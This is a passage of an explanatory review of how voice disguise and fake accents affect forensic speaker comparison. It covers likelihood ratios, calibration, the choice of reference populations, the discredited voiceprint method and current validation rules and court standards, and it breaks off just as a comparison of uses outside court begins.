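A recent Brazilian experiment gave more encouraging results. In *Fundamental frequency measures in the comparison of habitual and disguised voices*, Matheus, Berejuk and colleagues (2026) analysed the speech of 20 women and 20 men who read a ransom message normally and in a disguise of their choice. They measured the mean, median, minimum and maximum fundamental frequency (f0), as well as "base" f0, an estimate of the frequency to which a speaker's voice returns between rises in pitch.

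Mean f0 rose from 199 to 217 hertz, and median f0 also rose. The other three measures didn't change significantly, so Matheus and colleagues suggest that these measures could help examiners compare disguised voices. This would matter in practice because, in a survey they cite, 94% of examiners who compare voices reported using mean f0 and only 25% reported using base f0.

The women's average pitch hardly changed, from 248 to 250 hertz, because nine of them lowered their pitch and nine raised it. Their individual means became much more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 28 to 47 hertz.

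Base f0 has the same problem. The men's average rose only from 112 to 124 hertz, but the highest value for any man rose from 139 to 228, so at least one man's base f0 must have risen by 88 hertz or more. An examiner who assumed that disguise does not affect this measure would probably have excluded him as the speaker. In the Czech results, a pressed voice also consistently shifted a similar baseline measure, and in Brazil a strained voice was one of the two most common disguises.

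The minimum and maximum f0 may be stable because of pitch-tracking errors, which seem to have affected both. In ordinary speech, the average minimum was 82 hertz for women and 77 for men, although the men's mean f0 was about 100 hertz lower. The men's average maximum was 441 hertz, even though the researchers had set the pitch analysis to a ceiling of 300. A measure that barely distinguishes women from men is also unlikely to distinguish one man from another.

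Matheus and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on how much each person's f0 varies without disguise, and they recommend testing whether the three measures can be used to tell people apart. Until someone does this, the results don't justify treating any of them as a reliable sign of identity.

### The case for expert phonetic analysis

The strongest argument for phonetic analysis is that an expert can look for whatever the speaker forgot to change, even if no single measurement is reliable. A man who fakes a French accent may replace his *h* sounds but still begin his vowels like a German. Another may raise his pitch for a whole call but keep his regional accent, as many of Masthoff's speakers did. The examiner can find the few seconds in which a disguise slips, set aside the features the speaker has disguised, and ask how common the remaining ones are in the relevant population.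 Speaker verification software pools the whole recording, so a brief slip has little effect on its score.

An expert can also use sounds that people don't think to disguise. The Chinese study focused on these, collecting coughs, laughs, sniffs and similar noises from 75 people. A half-second "hmm" was the most informative. Listeners made errors on 20% of the pairs, and the better software system had an EER of about 6%. But the speakers made these noises on request in their normal voices. Zhang and colleagues assumed, but didn't test, that people disguising their voices would leave these noises unchanged.

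Expert analysis is attractive because it is flexible, but that flexibility makes its accuracy hard to judge. An examiner who already suspects a man can count every similarity as evidence of identity and explain every difference as part of the disguise, which could make an innocent man look guilty. Růžičková knew that each pair of Czech recordings came from the same man, so her ratings don't show how often she would have matched the wrong person.

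To measure that, researchers need to give examiners disguised recordings from the same person and from different people, without revealing which are which. Bartle and Dellwo (2015) made a start on this by comparing forensic phoneticians with untrained listeners on voiced and whispered speech. The Czech and Brazilian measurements can't be used to calculate an error rate, because both studies compared each speaker only with themselves.

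Such tests are widely needed. Pettinato cites a 2016 INTERPOL survey in which 32% of the participating European law enforcement agencies based their speaker comparisons on listening alone. An agency can't assume that its examiners recognise disguised voices reliably just because they are experienced, and it can't assume that its software does either.

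## What does disguise do to the strength of evidence, and can an examiner correct for it?

Disguise usually makes the evidence against a guilty speaker look weaker than it is, and sometimes makes it point to somebody else. An examiner can correct for this with recordings of other people using the same disguise, but the evidence will still be weaker than an undisguised voice would have given, because no calculation can recover the information that the disguise hides. Without such recordings, an attempted correction can produce strong evidence against an innocent person.

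### A threatening call and a police interview

*Questions, propositions and assessing different levels of evidence* (Hughes and Rhodes, 2018) describes the usual British case, such as comparing a threatening telephone call with a police interview. Suppose the caller disguised his voice and the suspect spoke normally in the interview. The prosecution's hypothesis is that the suspect made the call, and the defence's is that someone else did.

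By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio multiplies the odds based on the other evidence. Suppose the suspect did make the call, but the other evidence puts the odds that he did at only 1 to 100. If he used his ordinary voice, the likelihood ratio might be 1,000, which would raise the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. If he disguised his voice and this cut the ratio to 0.5, the odds would fall to 1 to 200, or about 0.5%.

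The software could have produced the ratio of 0.5 while working correctly. If the laboratory calibrated it on undisguised speech, the ratio reflects how probable the score would be if both recordings were in an ordinary voice, so it is unsuitable for a case where a speaker may have disguised their voice.

### Which way the error goes

In an invented example where both recordings are in an ordinary voice, same-speaker pairs score 4 on average and different-speaker pairs score 0. When the caller uses a certain disguise, the averages fall to 1 and −1. All four sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

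An undisguised call by the suspect would typically score 4, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3,000. The table shows what the examiner would report for a disguised call. In the last column, the examiner has noticed that the disguise lowers same-speaker scores by 3 points, so adds 3 to the score before using the ordinary calibration.

| Who made the disguised call | Score | Calibrated on ordinary speech | Calibrated on the same disguise | Ordinary calibration after adding 3 points |
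|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect, typical score | 1 | 1/55 | 7.4 | 3,000 |
| Another man, typical score | −1 | 1/160,000 | 1/7.4 | 1 |
| Another man, fairly high score | 0 | 1/3,000 | 1 | 55 |

With ordinary calibration, every ratio in the table favours different speakers, including the one for the guilty suspect. The experiments described earlier found errors in the same direction, so disguise tends to help the guilty. In the test by Kajarekar and colleagues, disguise caused only false rejections at the ordinary threshold, and the phoneticians' vocal changes shifted likelihood ratios towards different speakers.

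Suitable calibration raises the guilty suspect's ratio from 1/55 to 7.4, which is far below 3,000 but correctly supports the claim that the suspect is the caller. It also weakens the evidence that would clear an innocent person. An innocent suspect's ratio would typically be 1/7.4 with the disguise, compared with 1/3,000 if the real caller had spoken normally.

The shortcut in the last column is dangerous, although it looks reasonable. It restores the guilty suspect's ratio to 3,000 only by ignoring how the disguise changes other people's scores. As a result, half of all innocent suspects would get a ratio above 1, and about one in six would get 55 or more. With suitable calibration, a score of 0 would have given a ratio of 1, which supports neither side.

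A phonetician can make the same mistake without software. Suppose an examiner compares ten independent features of two voices. Six match, and each match is twice as probable if the speaker is the same. Four differ, and each difference is four times as probable if the speakers are different. The matches multiply to 64 and the differences to 1/256, so the overall ratio is 1/4. An examiner who attributed all four differences to disguise and dropped them would report a ratio of 64.

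Disguise may well explain some of the differences between the recordings, but the examiner still has to estimate how often people using this disguise would depart from their ordinary voices in the same way, and how often two different people would differ like that. If the disguise makes a difference equally probable whether the recordings come from one speaker or two, the likelihood ratio for that difference is 1, and it supports neither hypothesis. Matches need the same scrutiny, since a match in pitch is weak evidence if the caller was deliberately changing his pitch.

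### Who else could have made the call?

The defence may argue that somebody else was speaking, but it rarely says which group of people that speaker would come from. Hughes and Rhodes report from their own casework that they receive a well-formed defence hypothesis in fewer than 5% of criminal cases. It usually arrives very close to the trial, whereas the examiner normally finishes the report between six weeks and 18 months before the trial. The examiner therefore has to choose the relevant population, often without knowing whether anyone will later claim that the caller's accent was fake.

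The usual principle is that the offender's voice defines the population, not the suspect's. If the caller has a Russian accent, that could mean people who really speak with a Russian accent or local people who are imitating one. The right population contains both, in proportion to how likely each is to have made the call:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{p(\text{score}\mid\text{suspect imitating})}{q\,p(\text{score}\mid\text{genuine speaker})+(1-q)\,p(\text{score}\mid\text{other imitator})}$$

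Here the suspect is a local man without a Russian accent, and *q* is the probability that the caller's accent was genuine if the suspect didn't make the call. Suppose the score has a probability density of 0.20 if the caller was the suspect imitating the accent, 0.01 if he was a genuine speaker, and 0.05 if he was another local imitator. Local imitators might well score higher against the suspect than Russians do, because they share his native accent. The likelihood ratio is 20 if the examiner considers only genuine speakers as alternatives to the suspect, 4 if the examiner considers only imitators, and 6.7 if the two are equally likely (*q* = 0.5).

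Choosing the apparent accent would therefore overstate the evidence fivefold compared with choosing imitators. How often people fake that accent is unknown, and *q* depends on it, so the examiner could report the ratio for several values of *q*. Hughes and Rhodes worry that offering several conclusions could look like coaching the defence, which might pick the one it preferred. But a single figure would depend just as much on *q*, and the reader might not realise it.

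In *Database selection for forensic voice comparison*, Morrison, Ochoa and Thiruvaran suggest another way to define the population. Investigators normally submit two recordings for comparison only if the voices sound fairly alike, so the population should consist of speakers who sound enough like the offender that an investigator would have submitted their recordings too. The examiner then needn't decide whether an accent is genuine. However, this definition works less well if the police arrested a local man because the call came from his telephone, since they may then submit two recordings that sound nothing alike.

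### Is the accent itself evidence?

Forensic scientists have also argued about whether examiners should use the caller's accent to choose the relevant population. In *Refining the relevant population in forensic voice comparison*, Morrison, Enzinger and Zhang (2016) argue that they should, because otherwise the population could become too broad to sample properly and the examiner could badly misstate the strength of the evidence. In *Reply to Morrison et al. (2016) Refining the relevant population*, Hicks, Biedermann and colleagues (2017) accept that the examiner needs well-defined hypotheses. But they point out that narrowing the population uses up information that is itself evidence, and that an expert may need to state its value.

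Hughes and Rhodes draw on both positions. They separate features of the voice that the speaker shares with a group, such as a regional accent, from those that distinguish him within that group. If 2% of people in the United Kingdom have a particular accent, and both the caller and the suspect have it, the accent alone gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.02, or 50. They add that the numerator is no longer 1 if the caller may have disguised his voice.

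In one of their examples, a young man with an Australian accent makes hoax emergency calls from telephone boxes around Greater Manchester. If two in 1,000 possible callers really have the accent, and one in 1,000 of the others would fake it, the chance that someone other than the suspect would produce an Australian accent is about three in 1,000 rather than two.

| What the examiner assumes about the accent | Ratio for an Australian suspect | Ratio for a Manchester suspect |
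|---|---|---|
| It must be genuine | 500 | 0 |
| It may be genuine or fake | About 330 | About 1/3 |
| It is certainly fake | Near 0 | About 1 |

An examiner who never considers a fake accent would rule out the man from Manchester. If the examiner does consider one, the accent is only weak evidence that he isn't the caller. Proof that the accent was fake would make him an ordinary candidate again, but it wouldn't distinguish him from other local men who could have imitated it. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and nobody has published a figure that could replace it.

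A rare accent can also outweigh evidence from the rest of the voice. Hughes and Rhodes imagine a man with a London accent committing a sexual assault in a Scottish Highland village. The suspect also has a London accent, but other features of his voice moderately support the view that he is a different speaker. If the likelihood ratio is 500 for the accent and 1/50 for the other features, the product is 10, which still favours the same speaker. Hughes and Rhodes do not settle how an examiner should handle this conflict. But if the offender could have faked the accent, a ratio of 500 is too high and would overstate the evidence against an innocent Londoner.

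### Reference speakers with the wrong accent

The most detailed test of using a reference population with the wrong accent involved no imitation. Watt, Llamas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the effects of accent-mismatched reference population databases*, recorded 60 men from Newcastle, Sunderland and Middlesbrough in mock police interviews. They split two minutes of each man's speech in half and used Nuance Forensics 11.1, an i-vector system, to compare every first half with every second half. This gave 60 same-speaker and 3,540 different-speaker comparisons.

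Watt and colleagues then calculated the likelihood ratios with different sets of reference speakers. One set was the north-eastern men, leaving out whoever was in the comparison. Another was 100 Cambridge students with standard southern accents.

| Reference speakers | Cllr |
|---|---|
| 60 north-eastern | 0.145 |
| 60 north-eastern and 60 southern | 0.198 |
| 60 north-eastern and 100 southern | 0.218 |
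| 100 southern | 0.427 |

The equal error rate (EER) and Cllr-min were zero every time, so all the loss came from calibration. With southern reference speakers, the median likelihood ratio for same-speaker pairs was about 100 times as high as with north-eastern ones. The southern voices scored lower against a north-eastern recording, which made a high score look rarer than it was among north-eastern speakers.

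This happens easily with the invented scores. A score of 4 gives a ratio of about 3,000 when other people's scores average 0, but about 270,000 if the examiner chooses reference speakers whose scores average −1.

This error works against innocent suspects, since all the misleading ratios in these tests came from pairs of different speakers and wrongly supported the view that they were the same person. Suppose a caller fakes a Russian accent and the police arrest a man who really has one. If the examiner uses local people without the accent as the reference speakers, any resemblance between the two accents will look more remarkable than it should. On a verbal scale that Watt and colleagues reproduce, a hundredfold increase in a ratio, from 50 to 5,000, would turn "moderate support" into "strong support".

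An examiner could not safely correct for disguise by dividing every ratio by 100, because the shift varied greatly between speakers and sometimes went in the opposite direction. Watt and colleagues therefore advise against any standard adjustment.

Mixing the two accents was less harmful. With all 160 reference speakers, the median same-speaker ratio stayed within the same power of ten as with the north-eastern men alone. A pool of genuine speakers and imitators might therefore be a reasonable compromise when an examiner can't tell whether an accent is fake. However, the make-up of the pool also matters, because reducing the number of southern speakers from 100 to 60 lowered the same-speaker ratios by about a factor of ten on average.

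Both halves of each recording came from one session in a good studio, so the ratios are much higher than a real case would give, and the comparison between reference groups is more informative. Everyone also spoke in their own accent, so the hundredfold increase can't be applied to a case in which only one recording has a fake accent.

Swiss researchers Möller, Fröhlich and colleagues found a smaller problem with genuine dialects when they tested 102 men from Zurich, Bern, Valais and Graubünden (IAFPA *Book of Abstracts*, 2025). Each man recorded a minute of spontaneous speech, two minutes of reading in dialect and 25 seconds of reading in standard German. The men used an app under remote supervision, so background noise varied. VOCALISE 2021 had an EER of 0.3% to 1.1% and a Cllr of 0.02 to 0.09.

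The system did better when the reference recordings contained no standard German. The results are preliminary, and the abstract does not state how much of the range was due to the choice of reference speakers. But even the highest Cllr is low, so a laboratory without a matching dialect collection might still get useful results from modern software. Whether the same would be true of a fake dialect is unknown.

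Besides accent, an examiner can also choose reference speakers by social class and age. When Hughes and Foulkes (2015) varied these in *The relevant population in forensic voice comparison*, the strength of evidence in individual comparisons changed substantially. A narrow, appropriate population gave the best results.

### Calibrating on the same disguise

The most promising remedy is to calibrate the system on people who use the caller's disguise in one recording and their ordinary voice in the other. In his keynote abstract (Odyssey 2026, *Keynote Speakers*, 2026), Daniel Ramos describes calibration and validation for the particular case as central to forensic speaker recognition.

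The best evidence that suitable calibration could work comes from the study of bilingual Canadian women, where calibrating on the correct pair of languages removed most of the error in the worst condition. The evidence for disguise itself is less direct. Hughes and colleagues recommend including whispered speech in the calibration data for cases that involve whisper, and expect tailored data to help with other vocal changes too, but they calibrated only on ordinary speech. The tuning that helped Skarnitzl and colleagues was for a software disguise that applied the same change to every voice.

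Even ideal calibration would not restore the discrimination lost to disguise, and suitable recordings for calibration are hard to find. In *Collection and analysis of multi-condition audio recordings for forensic automatic speaker recognition*, Klug, Jessen and colleagues searched the case archives of the German Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) for at least 20 German-speaking men recorded in both a voice message and a telephone call. Over the two-and-a-half-year project they found seven, one of whom had unusually low scores even when his own recordings were compared with each other. If the police can find only seven men for such an ordinary mismatch between recordings, they are unlikely to find 20 who faked a Russian accent in one recording and spoke normally in another.

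A laboratory would probably have to ask volunteers to imitate the disguise. If it had only a small group, it could limit the risk by using the calibration method that Hughes and colleagues chose for their 20 speakers, which moves likelihood ratios closer to 1 when there is little data. But volunteers may not disguise their voices as the caller did. For instance, one phonetician raised his larynx to reach a high pitch, while others tried not to. If the volunteers change their voices more than the caller did, the laboratory will expect very low same-speaker scores, and its correction may be large enough to incriminate an innocent suspect.

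### Asking the suspect to repeat the disguise

An examiner could instead remove the mismatch by asking the suspect to whisper or put on the accent, since most systems do better when both recordings contain the same kind of speech. Klug and colleagues cite an experiment by Kelly and Hansen with an x-vector system, which had an EER of about 20% when only one recording was whispered and at most 7.36% when both were. When speakers raised their voices to be heard over noise, the EER was at most 3.62% if only one recording contained raised speech and at most 2.12% if both did. The six phoneticians' results also support matching the recordings, except for whisper.

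Unlike the volunteers in these experiments, a guilty suspect has a reason to perform badly. He can whisper differently, exaggerate the accent or claim he can't do it. Watt and colleagues note that even in ordinary police interviews, suspects are often uncooperative or give short, quiet answers.

An innocent suspect, by contrast, may move his voice towards the caller's if he hears the call and tries to copy it. The untrained Finns who imitated celebrities moved their voices towards some of their targets, though their scores stayed far below those of genuine recordings. Describing the disguise, for example by asking him to pinch his nose, would be safer than playing him the call, but an accent might be hard to describe without demonstrating it.

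Comparing two recordings made in the same disguise also requires its own calibration. Different people may sound more alike when they whisper or speak in falsetto, so a high score may mean less than usual. Klug and colleagues warn that a match in conditions the laboratory has not tested can lead to overconfident results. The calibration speakers would therefore have to use the disguise in both recordings. None of these experiments tested suspects, or volunteers playing them, who were asked to reproduce somebody else's disguise.

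### Adding a phonetician's analysis

Software and a phonetician can examine different evidence in the same call. Foulkes argues in a conference abstract that phonetic methods remain useful for short or poor recordings and are crucial for establishing the background population. Disguise is another reason to use them, because somebody has to recognise that a caller is lowering his larynx before a laboratory can look for calibration recordings of speakers doing the same.

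However, phonetic measurements may not add much identifying information by themselves. The Acoustical Society of America published a summary of a small experiment in which researchers tried to match vowels from low-pitched and disguised speech to the right one of ten speakers. They succeeded 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only 15.2% of the time when they used just the first two formants. Pitch and the third and fourth formants were more useful than the first two, but still only modestly effective.

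Combining the software's result with a phonetician's can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the software gives a likelihood ratio of 7.4 and a phonetician's analysis of the third formant gives 10. The combined ratio is 74 only if the two results are independent under both hypotheses. They probably aren't, because the software's MFCCs describe the shape of the spectrum, which includes the third formant. A habit such as pausing before certain words would be less likely to overlap with the software's evidence, provided the caller's disguise hadn't changed that habit.

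The phonetician should also reach a conclusion before seeing the software's score, since a high score could tempt them to dismiss differences as disguise. As a related precaution, the Forensic Voice Centre in York has a second analyst form an independent, "semi-blind" conclusion in every voice comparison, according to Thomas, Earnshaw and colleagues in the IAFPA abstracts. The centre also planned to report how often its analysts agree. Frequent agreement would show that the procedure is consistent, but both analysts could still be wrong about the same disguised voice.

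### Cutting out unusable passages

Speakers don't always keep up a disguise, and some whisper or shout for only part of a recording. An examiner can remove the affected passages and compare the rest. Klug and colleagues prepared the German recordings this way, cutting falsetto, whisper, screaming and laughter to leave only neutral speech. They also discarded whole recordings in which the speaker sounded emotional, tired or drunk, after preliminary tests linked such recordings to poorer performance.

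This leaves less speech to compare. Klug and colleagues required at least ten seconds, because a study by Nash had found that an i-vector system's errors rose steeply below that length. Shorter recordings lowered same-speaker scores and raised different-speaker scores, so cutting too much can make it harder both to recognise a guilty speaker and to exclude an innocent one. Newer networks seem to need less speech, so the ten-second minimum may be too strict for them, but it is unclear what the new minimum should be.

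A long recording of the suspect partly compensates for a short one of the caller. In Nash's tests, comparing 10 seconds with 30 worked better than comparing 10 with 10. If the caller left several short voice notes, an examiner may also be able to join their usable parts. Thomas and colleagues do this only for notes that appear to belong to one conversation, and they state that assumption in the report. If two people had shared the telephone, the joined recording would mix their voices.

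The choice of passages can bias the result. An examiner who listens to the suspect first may keep the passages that sound like him and treat the rest as disguised. The examiner could avoid this by having a colleague who hasn't heard the suspect's interview choose the passages. Even then, the colleague can't be certain that a neutral-sounding passage is in the caller's ordinary voice. Selecting passages doesn't help if the caller speaks with a lowered larynx or a convincing accent throughout.

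### Declining the case

Klug and colleagues report that over about 15 years, only 10% to 20% of the BKA's speaker comparison cases met the requirements for automatic comparison. These cover the quality and amount of speech, as well as consistency in language and recording conditions. The share had recently fallen, possibly because the police were submitting fewer telephone calls. The figures don't show how many cases failed because of disguise. Examiners could still do a phonetic analysis in most of the excluded cases.

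The Forensic Voice Centre screens every recording before starting a full comparison and tells the client whether it seems suitable. Rhodes, Nuttall and colleagues report in the IAFPA abstracts that the centre has begun comparing these early judgements with the eventual results. This could show whether screening reliably identifies unsuitable recordings, though screening can't detect a disguise that sounds natural.

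A laboratory should decide whether to decline a comparison before it sees the likelihood ratio. Otherwise it might abandon a disguised call when the ratio is low but report one when the ratio is high, and the reports that reached court would make its method look better than it is.

Declining to make the comparison can also harm suspects. A caller's disguise may leave enough of the voice unchanged to give a ratio of 1/7.4 in favour of an innocent man, as in the invented example, and he loses that evidence if nobody makes the comparison. The police or a jury may then judge the recordings by ear, even though untrained listeners often fail to recognise a disguised speaker.

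## When should courts and other users rely on voice identification?

A court can reasonably rely on a voice comparison if the examiner has tested the method on recordings like those in the case, including any disguise, and reports how strongly the result supports each side. Few laboratories could run such a test for a fake accent, because they would first need recordings of other people faking it. Courts trusted voice identification too much when a method called voiceprinting seemed as reliable as fingerprints.

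### The rise and fall of the voiceprint

A spectrogram is a picture of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. During the Second World War, Gray and Kopp at Bell Telephone Laboratories studied whether spectrograms of speech could identify people heard on enemy radio. Their 1944 report, which stayed secret until 1960, was cautious. According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, they knew that one person's patterns could change with the microphone, the speaker's emotions or deliberate disguise. They also wanted statistics on how common each feature was. They planned an experiment with repeated recordings and disguised voices but may never have completed it.

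Lawrence Kersta, who also worked at Bell, dropped most of these precautions. In the method he published in 1962, examiners compared spectrograms of ten common words by eye, without listening to the recordings. He reported that they identified the right speaker 99.65% of the time. His examiners were high-school students with one week of training, according to OSAC's *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024), an overview by a US body that develops forensic standards. But the test was much easier than a criminal case, because the right speaker was always among the candidates and the speakers said the words in isolation.

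Oscar Tosi's team at Michigan State University then ran a much larger test, with 29 trained examiners and 34,996 comparisons. In the conditions most like casework, examiners who had to give an answer wrongly matched two speakers about 6% of the time and wrongly eliminated the right speaker about 13% of the time. The team estimated that letting examiners give no opinion would cut these rates to about 2% and 5%, but leave a quarter of the comparisons undecided. FBI examiners later reported error rates of 0.31% and 0.53%, but they reached a decision in 34.8% of 2,000 comparisons, and a method can look very accurate when its users decide only the easy ones.

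In 1979, the US National Research Council concluded that neither theory nor representative data supported the method's assumptions about how much one person's speech varies and how much different people's speech overlaps. It urged great caution in forensic use.

Courts disagreed about voiceprints for years. In *People v. King* (1968), Kersta testified that his method was about as accurate as fingerprinting, and seven scientific and technical witnesses for the defence opposed him. One of them, Ralph Vanderslice, presented experiments in which the same person produced very different spectrograms without trying to disguise their voice. Kersta admitted that his process was an art and his opinion entirely subjective. The appeal court ruled that the method was not certain enough for cases where a defendant's life or liberty might be at stake.

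A federal appeal court found in *United States v. Addison* (1974) that scientists did not generally accept voiceprinting. Maine's highest court nevertheless allowed it in *State v. Williams* (1978), reasoning that doubts about examiners' judgement affected the weight of the evidence, not whether a jury could hear it. OSAC now describes voiceprinting as discredited and cites *U.S. v. Angleton* (2003) as a case in which a court declared it inadmissible.

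Some official bodies and laws still use the idea of a voiceprint, although it has lost its scientific support. The state forensic laboratories in Maharashtra, India, describe the voice as "akin to a fingerprint", and Japan's National Research Institute of Police Science describes identifying people by voiceprint. US federal law lists a voice print as an example of "unique biometric data".

### A voice can be useful evidence without being unique

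People produce their voices anew each time they speak, unlike their fingerprints, which are fairly permanent. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* gives the example of Queen Elizabeth II, whose vowels changed substantially between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and those of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Different people's voices also overlap. The paper therefore rejects the idea that everybody has a stable, unique vocal pattern that an examiner can find.

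Speaker verification software can tell people apart very well even if no voice is unique. One recent system has an equal error rate (EER) of 0.39% on VoxCeleb1, which shows that voices differ enough for the software to separate most of the pairs in that test. The result does not show that nobody else sounds like a particular speaker, or that the software would do as well on a disguised voice.

Suppose a suspect's voice matches a caller's so closely that only one man in 1,000 would match as well by chance, while the real caller always would. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000, which is strong evidence, even though about 1,000 men in a city of a million would match. If only five men could have used the telephone, and all were equally likely to have done so, the odds that the suspect made the call rise from 1:4 to 250:1. If any man in the city could have made it, they rise from about 1:1,000,000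 to only about 1:1,000. Calling the result a "match" or an "identification" would hide this difference.

Voice cloning adds another problem, because a recording can closely match the voice of a person who never said the words. In Maryland, a school system placed a high-school principal on leave after an AI-generated recording seemed to capture him making racist and antisemitic remarks. In a 2025 listening test with clones of more than 200 people, listeners judged a clone and the real voice to be the same person in about 80% of trials, but recognised recordings as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. If somebody could have cloned the suspect's voice, a court has to consider that explanation as well as the usual two, that the suspect was speaking or that someone else was.

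### What current rules require

The most specific rules come from Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*. The 13 contributors came from universities, forensic laboratories and a Dutch prosecutor's office, among other places. Their recommendations cover systems that calculate numerical likelihood ratios, and ask the examiner to do the following:

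1. Tell the court which two hypotheses and which relevant population the comparison uses, and describe the conditions of both recordings.
2. Calibrate and test the system on different speakers from that population, using recordings like those in the case.
3. Describe these recordings to the court, and explain that choosing them was a subjective judgement.
4. Stop if suitable recordings are unavailable or the results are poorly calibrated.
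5. Check the likelihood ratio in the case against those from the test. If the test produced ratios between 1/1,000 and 100, for example, a ratio of 10,000 would be suspicious.

The consensus accepts any well-calibrated system with a Cllr below 1, even if it usually gives weak evidence. This is reasonable because several pieces of weak evidence can be strong when combined. For example, three independent pieces with a likelihood ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 125.

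The consensus mentions "deliberate disguise" only once, in an appendix that lists reasons why a speaker may sound different from one recording to another and is not part of the agreed recommendations. But disguise is one of the conditions of a recording, so the rules should apply to it once an examiner has noticed it. If a laboratory got a Cllr above 1, as happened with the six phoneticians' whisper, high pitch and lowered larynx, it would have to recalibrate the system on suitable recordings or stop.

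The rules offer less protection if nobody notices the disguise. The laboratory would test the system on ordinary speech, get excellent results and go ahead. Even the final check might not reveal the problem. In the invented example of a threatening call, the guilty suspect's disguise lowered the likelihood ratio to 1/55, an ordinary result for two different speakers.

The OSAC guide does not mention disguise. It describes seven methods of analysis and several ways of reporting conclusions, without recommending any of them. It advises that two recordings in different regional accents probably come from different people, because few people speak two dialects. That is sensible if both speakers are using their own accents, but in the example of the hoax caller with an Australian accent, the advice would help a guilty man from Manchester who had faked the accent. According to NIST's *Speaker Recognition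 Subcommittee* page, OSAC's drafting committee has been working on a guide to assessing mismatch between recordings. Advice on disguise would fit well there.

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a manual for phonetic analysis by human experts in December 2022. It does not cover automatic systems, which have had separate ENFSI guidelines since 2015. Under the manual, laboratories should validate the whole examination and use peer review and proficiency tests. Three of the manual's developers summarise it in IAFPA (2023), a book of conference abstracts. The summary lists dialect and foreign accent among the features that experts should analyse, but doesn't mention that a speaker might fake them.

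Other rules apply to forensic science as a whole. IAFPA's *Guidance* for members who do casework lists ISO 21043, a five-part international standard from 2025. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice* requires forensic providers to run quality-management systems. The code replaced the regulator's separate guidance on speech and audio. But Digital Forensics Magazine (2026) reports that version 2 of the code treats speech and audio analysis as an area for future regulation, so detailed requirements for voice comparison may not come soon.

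### How courts treat newer methods

US federal courts require the side offering expert evidence to show that the expert had sufficient facts, used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. The last requirement is especially relevant to disguise, because a system may be reliable for ordinary telephone calls, but an examiner who uses the same calibration for a whispered call hasn't applied it reliably. In a law review article, Morrison and Thompson advise courts on judging such evidence and discuss contextual bias, the risk that an examiner's knowledge of the case influences the result.

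Since 2015, the rules in England and Wales have emphasised that expert evidence needs a "sufficiently reliable scientific basis" (Morrison, 2018). Morrison's *Admissibility of forensic voice comparison testimony in England and Wales* describes several technical approaches that experts have used in the UK and reviews the case law on their admissibility.

Analysis by a human expert is harder to validate than software, because an expert cannot do thousands of test comparisons. Kirchhuebel, Brown and Foulkes (2023), in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, propose testing the individual expert's competence instead. Morrison objected, and *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) replies that his position wrongly allows only one way to show that a method is valid. Competency tests are a reasonable option for a method that depends on a person's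 judgement, but they would have to include disguised voices as well as ordinary ones, because passing a test on ordinary voices does not show that an expert can recognise disguised ones.

Australian courts have been less demanding. In a 2012 case in New South Wales, an expert compared voices by listening to them, measuring them and examining spectrograms. Nobody presented any test of how well this method worked, and *Empirical test of the performance of an acoustic-phonetic approach* notes that Australia's Uniform Evidence Acts do not require one. Likelihood ratios for voices have also featured in an Australian trial over a $150 million telephone fraud.

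Forensic examiners at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police report in the IAFPA abstracts that a Canadian court has for the first time accepted automatic speaker comparison as expert evidence. Their unit also records whether it suspects disguise in each voice comparison. These records could eventually show how often disguise occurs and how it affects the conclusions.

None of these decisions appears to have depended on a disguised voice or an imitated accent, so it is unclear how a judge would respond to an expert who attributed differences between two recordings to a fake accent. The judge could reasonably ask how often the expert reaches the right conclusion when other people fake that accent, and most experts would have no figure to give.

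### Should a court demand an explanation?

Nobody can fully explain why a neural network gives two recordings a particular score. Durán and colleagues argue that courts can rely on such a system anyway, if they have good reasons to believe that it is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism and describe three kinds of reasons:

- **Technical:** the system performs well in tests, including tests on recordings like those in the case.
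- **Scientific:** the task is possible in principle, as it is for voices, because people recognise one another by voice every day.
- **Social:** other experts have examined and accepted the method, and the person using it is properly qualified.

To show why accuracy is not enough, they cite a 2016 algorithm that supposedly recognised criminals from photographs of their faces. It was right about 90% of the time. But the photographs of criminals came from law enforcement and the others from the web, so the algorithm may have learned to tell the two kinds of photograph apart. There is also no sound theory that faces reveal criminality. An engineer could have explained which features the algorithm used, such as the distance between the eyes, but that would not have made its answers credible.

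The argument for requiring an explanation is that software can do well in tests for the wrong reasons. Durán and colleagues mention a program that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Speaker verification software might similarly respond to the telephone line instead of the voice, and a defendant who can't find out why it gave a high score will struggle to challenge that score. Some have also asked whether the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights requires explainable methods. Durán and colleagues accept that their argument would fail if it did.

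For disguised voices, suitable tests seem more useful than an explanation of the network. If an expert explained that a low score came from a change in the formants, the court still wouldn't know whether disguise or a different speaker had caused the change. Testing the system on other people using the same disguise would help answer that question. Similarly, Durán and colleagues point out that if a laboratory has tested a system only on native speakers of American English, nobody knows how it will perform on non-native speakers. The same problem applies to fake accents, so good results on ordinary speech do not justify relying on the system when an accent is fake.

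Durán and colleagues expect judges and juries to rely mainly on social reasons for trusting a method, since these are the easiest for non-experts to check. The history of voiceprints suggests this could be risky. *Nature* published Kersta's article, the FBI used spectrograms, and several courts admitted them before the method lost credibility. Three of the four researchers on Durán's team work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, so they have an interest in courts accepting forensic evidence from AI. A court should therefore ask for the test results as well as the expert's qualifications.

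Examiners can also explain their procedure without explaining the network. *How we use automatic speaker comparison in forensic practice*, by examiners who combine software with phonetic analysis, includes an explanatory note for readers of forensic reports. In a case of suspected disguise, such a note could describe how the caller seems to have changed his voice, who provided the calibration recordings and how closely their disguises resembled his. The defence could then challenge those choices, which are more likely to be wrong than the software's arithmetic.

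### How the cost of an error changes outside court

Other users of voice technology need different safeguards because the people they deal with have different motives. The table compares four uses. In the asylum case, "match" means the applicant's speech fits the place they say they come from.

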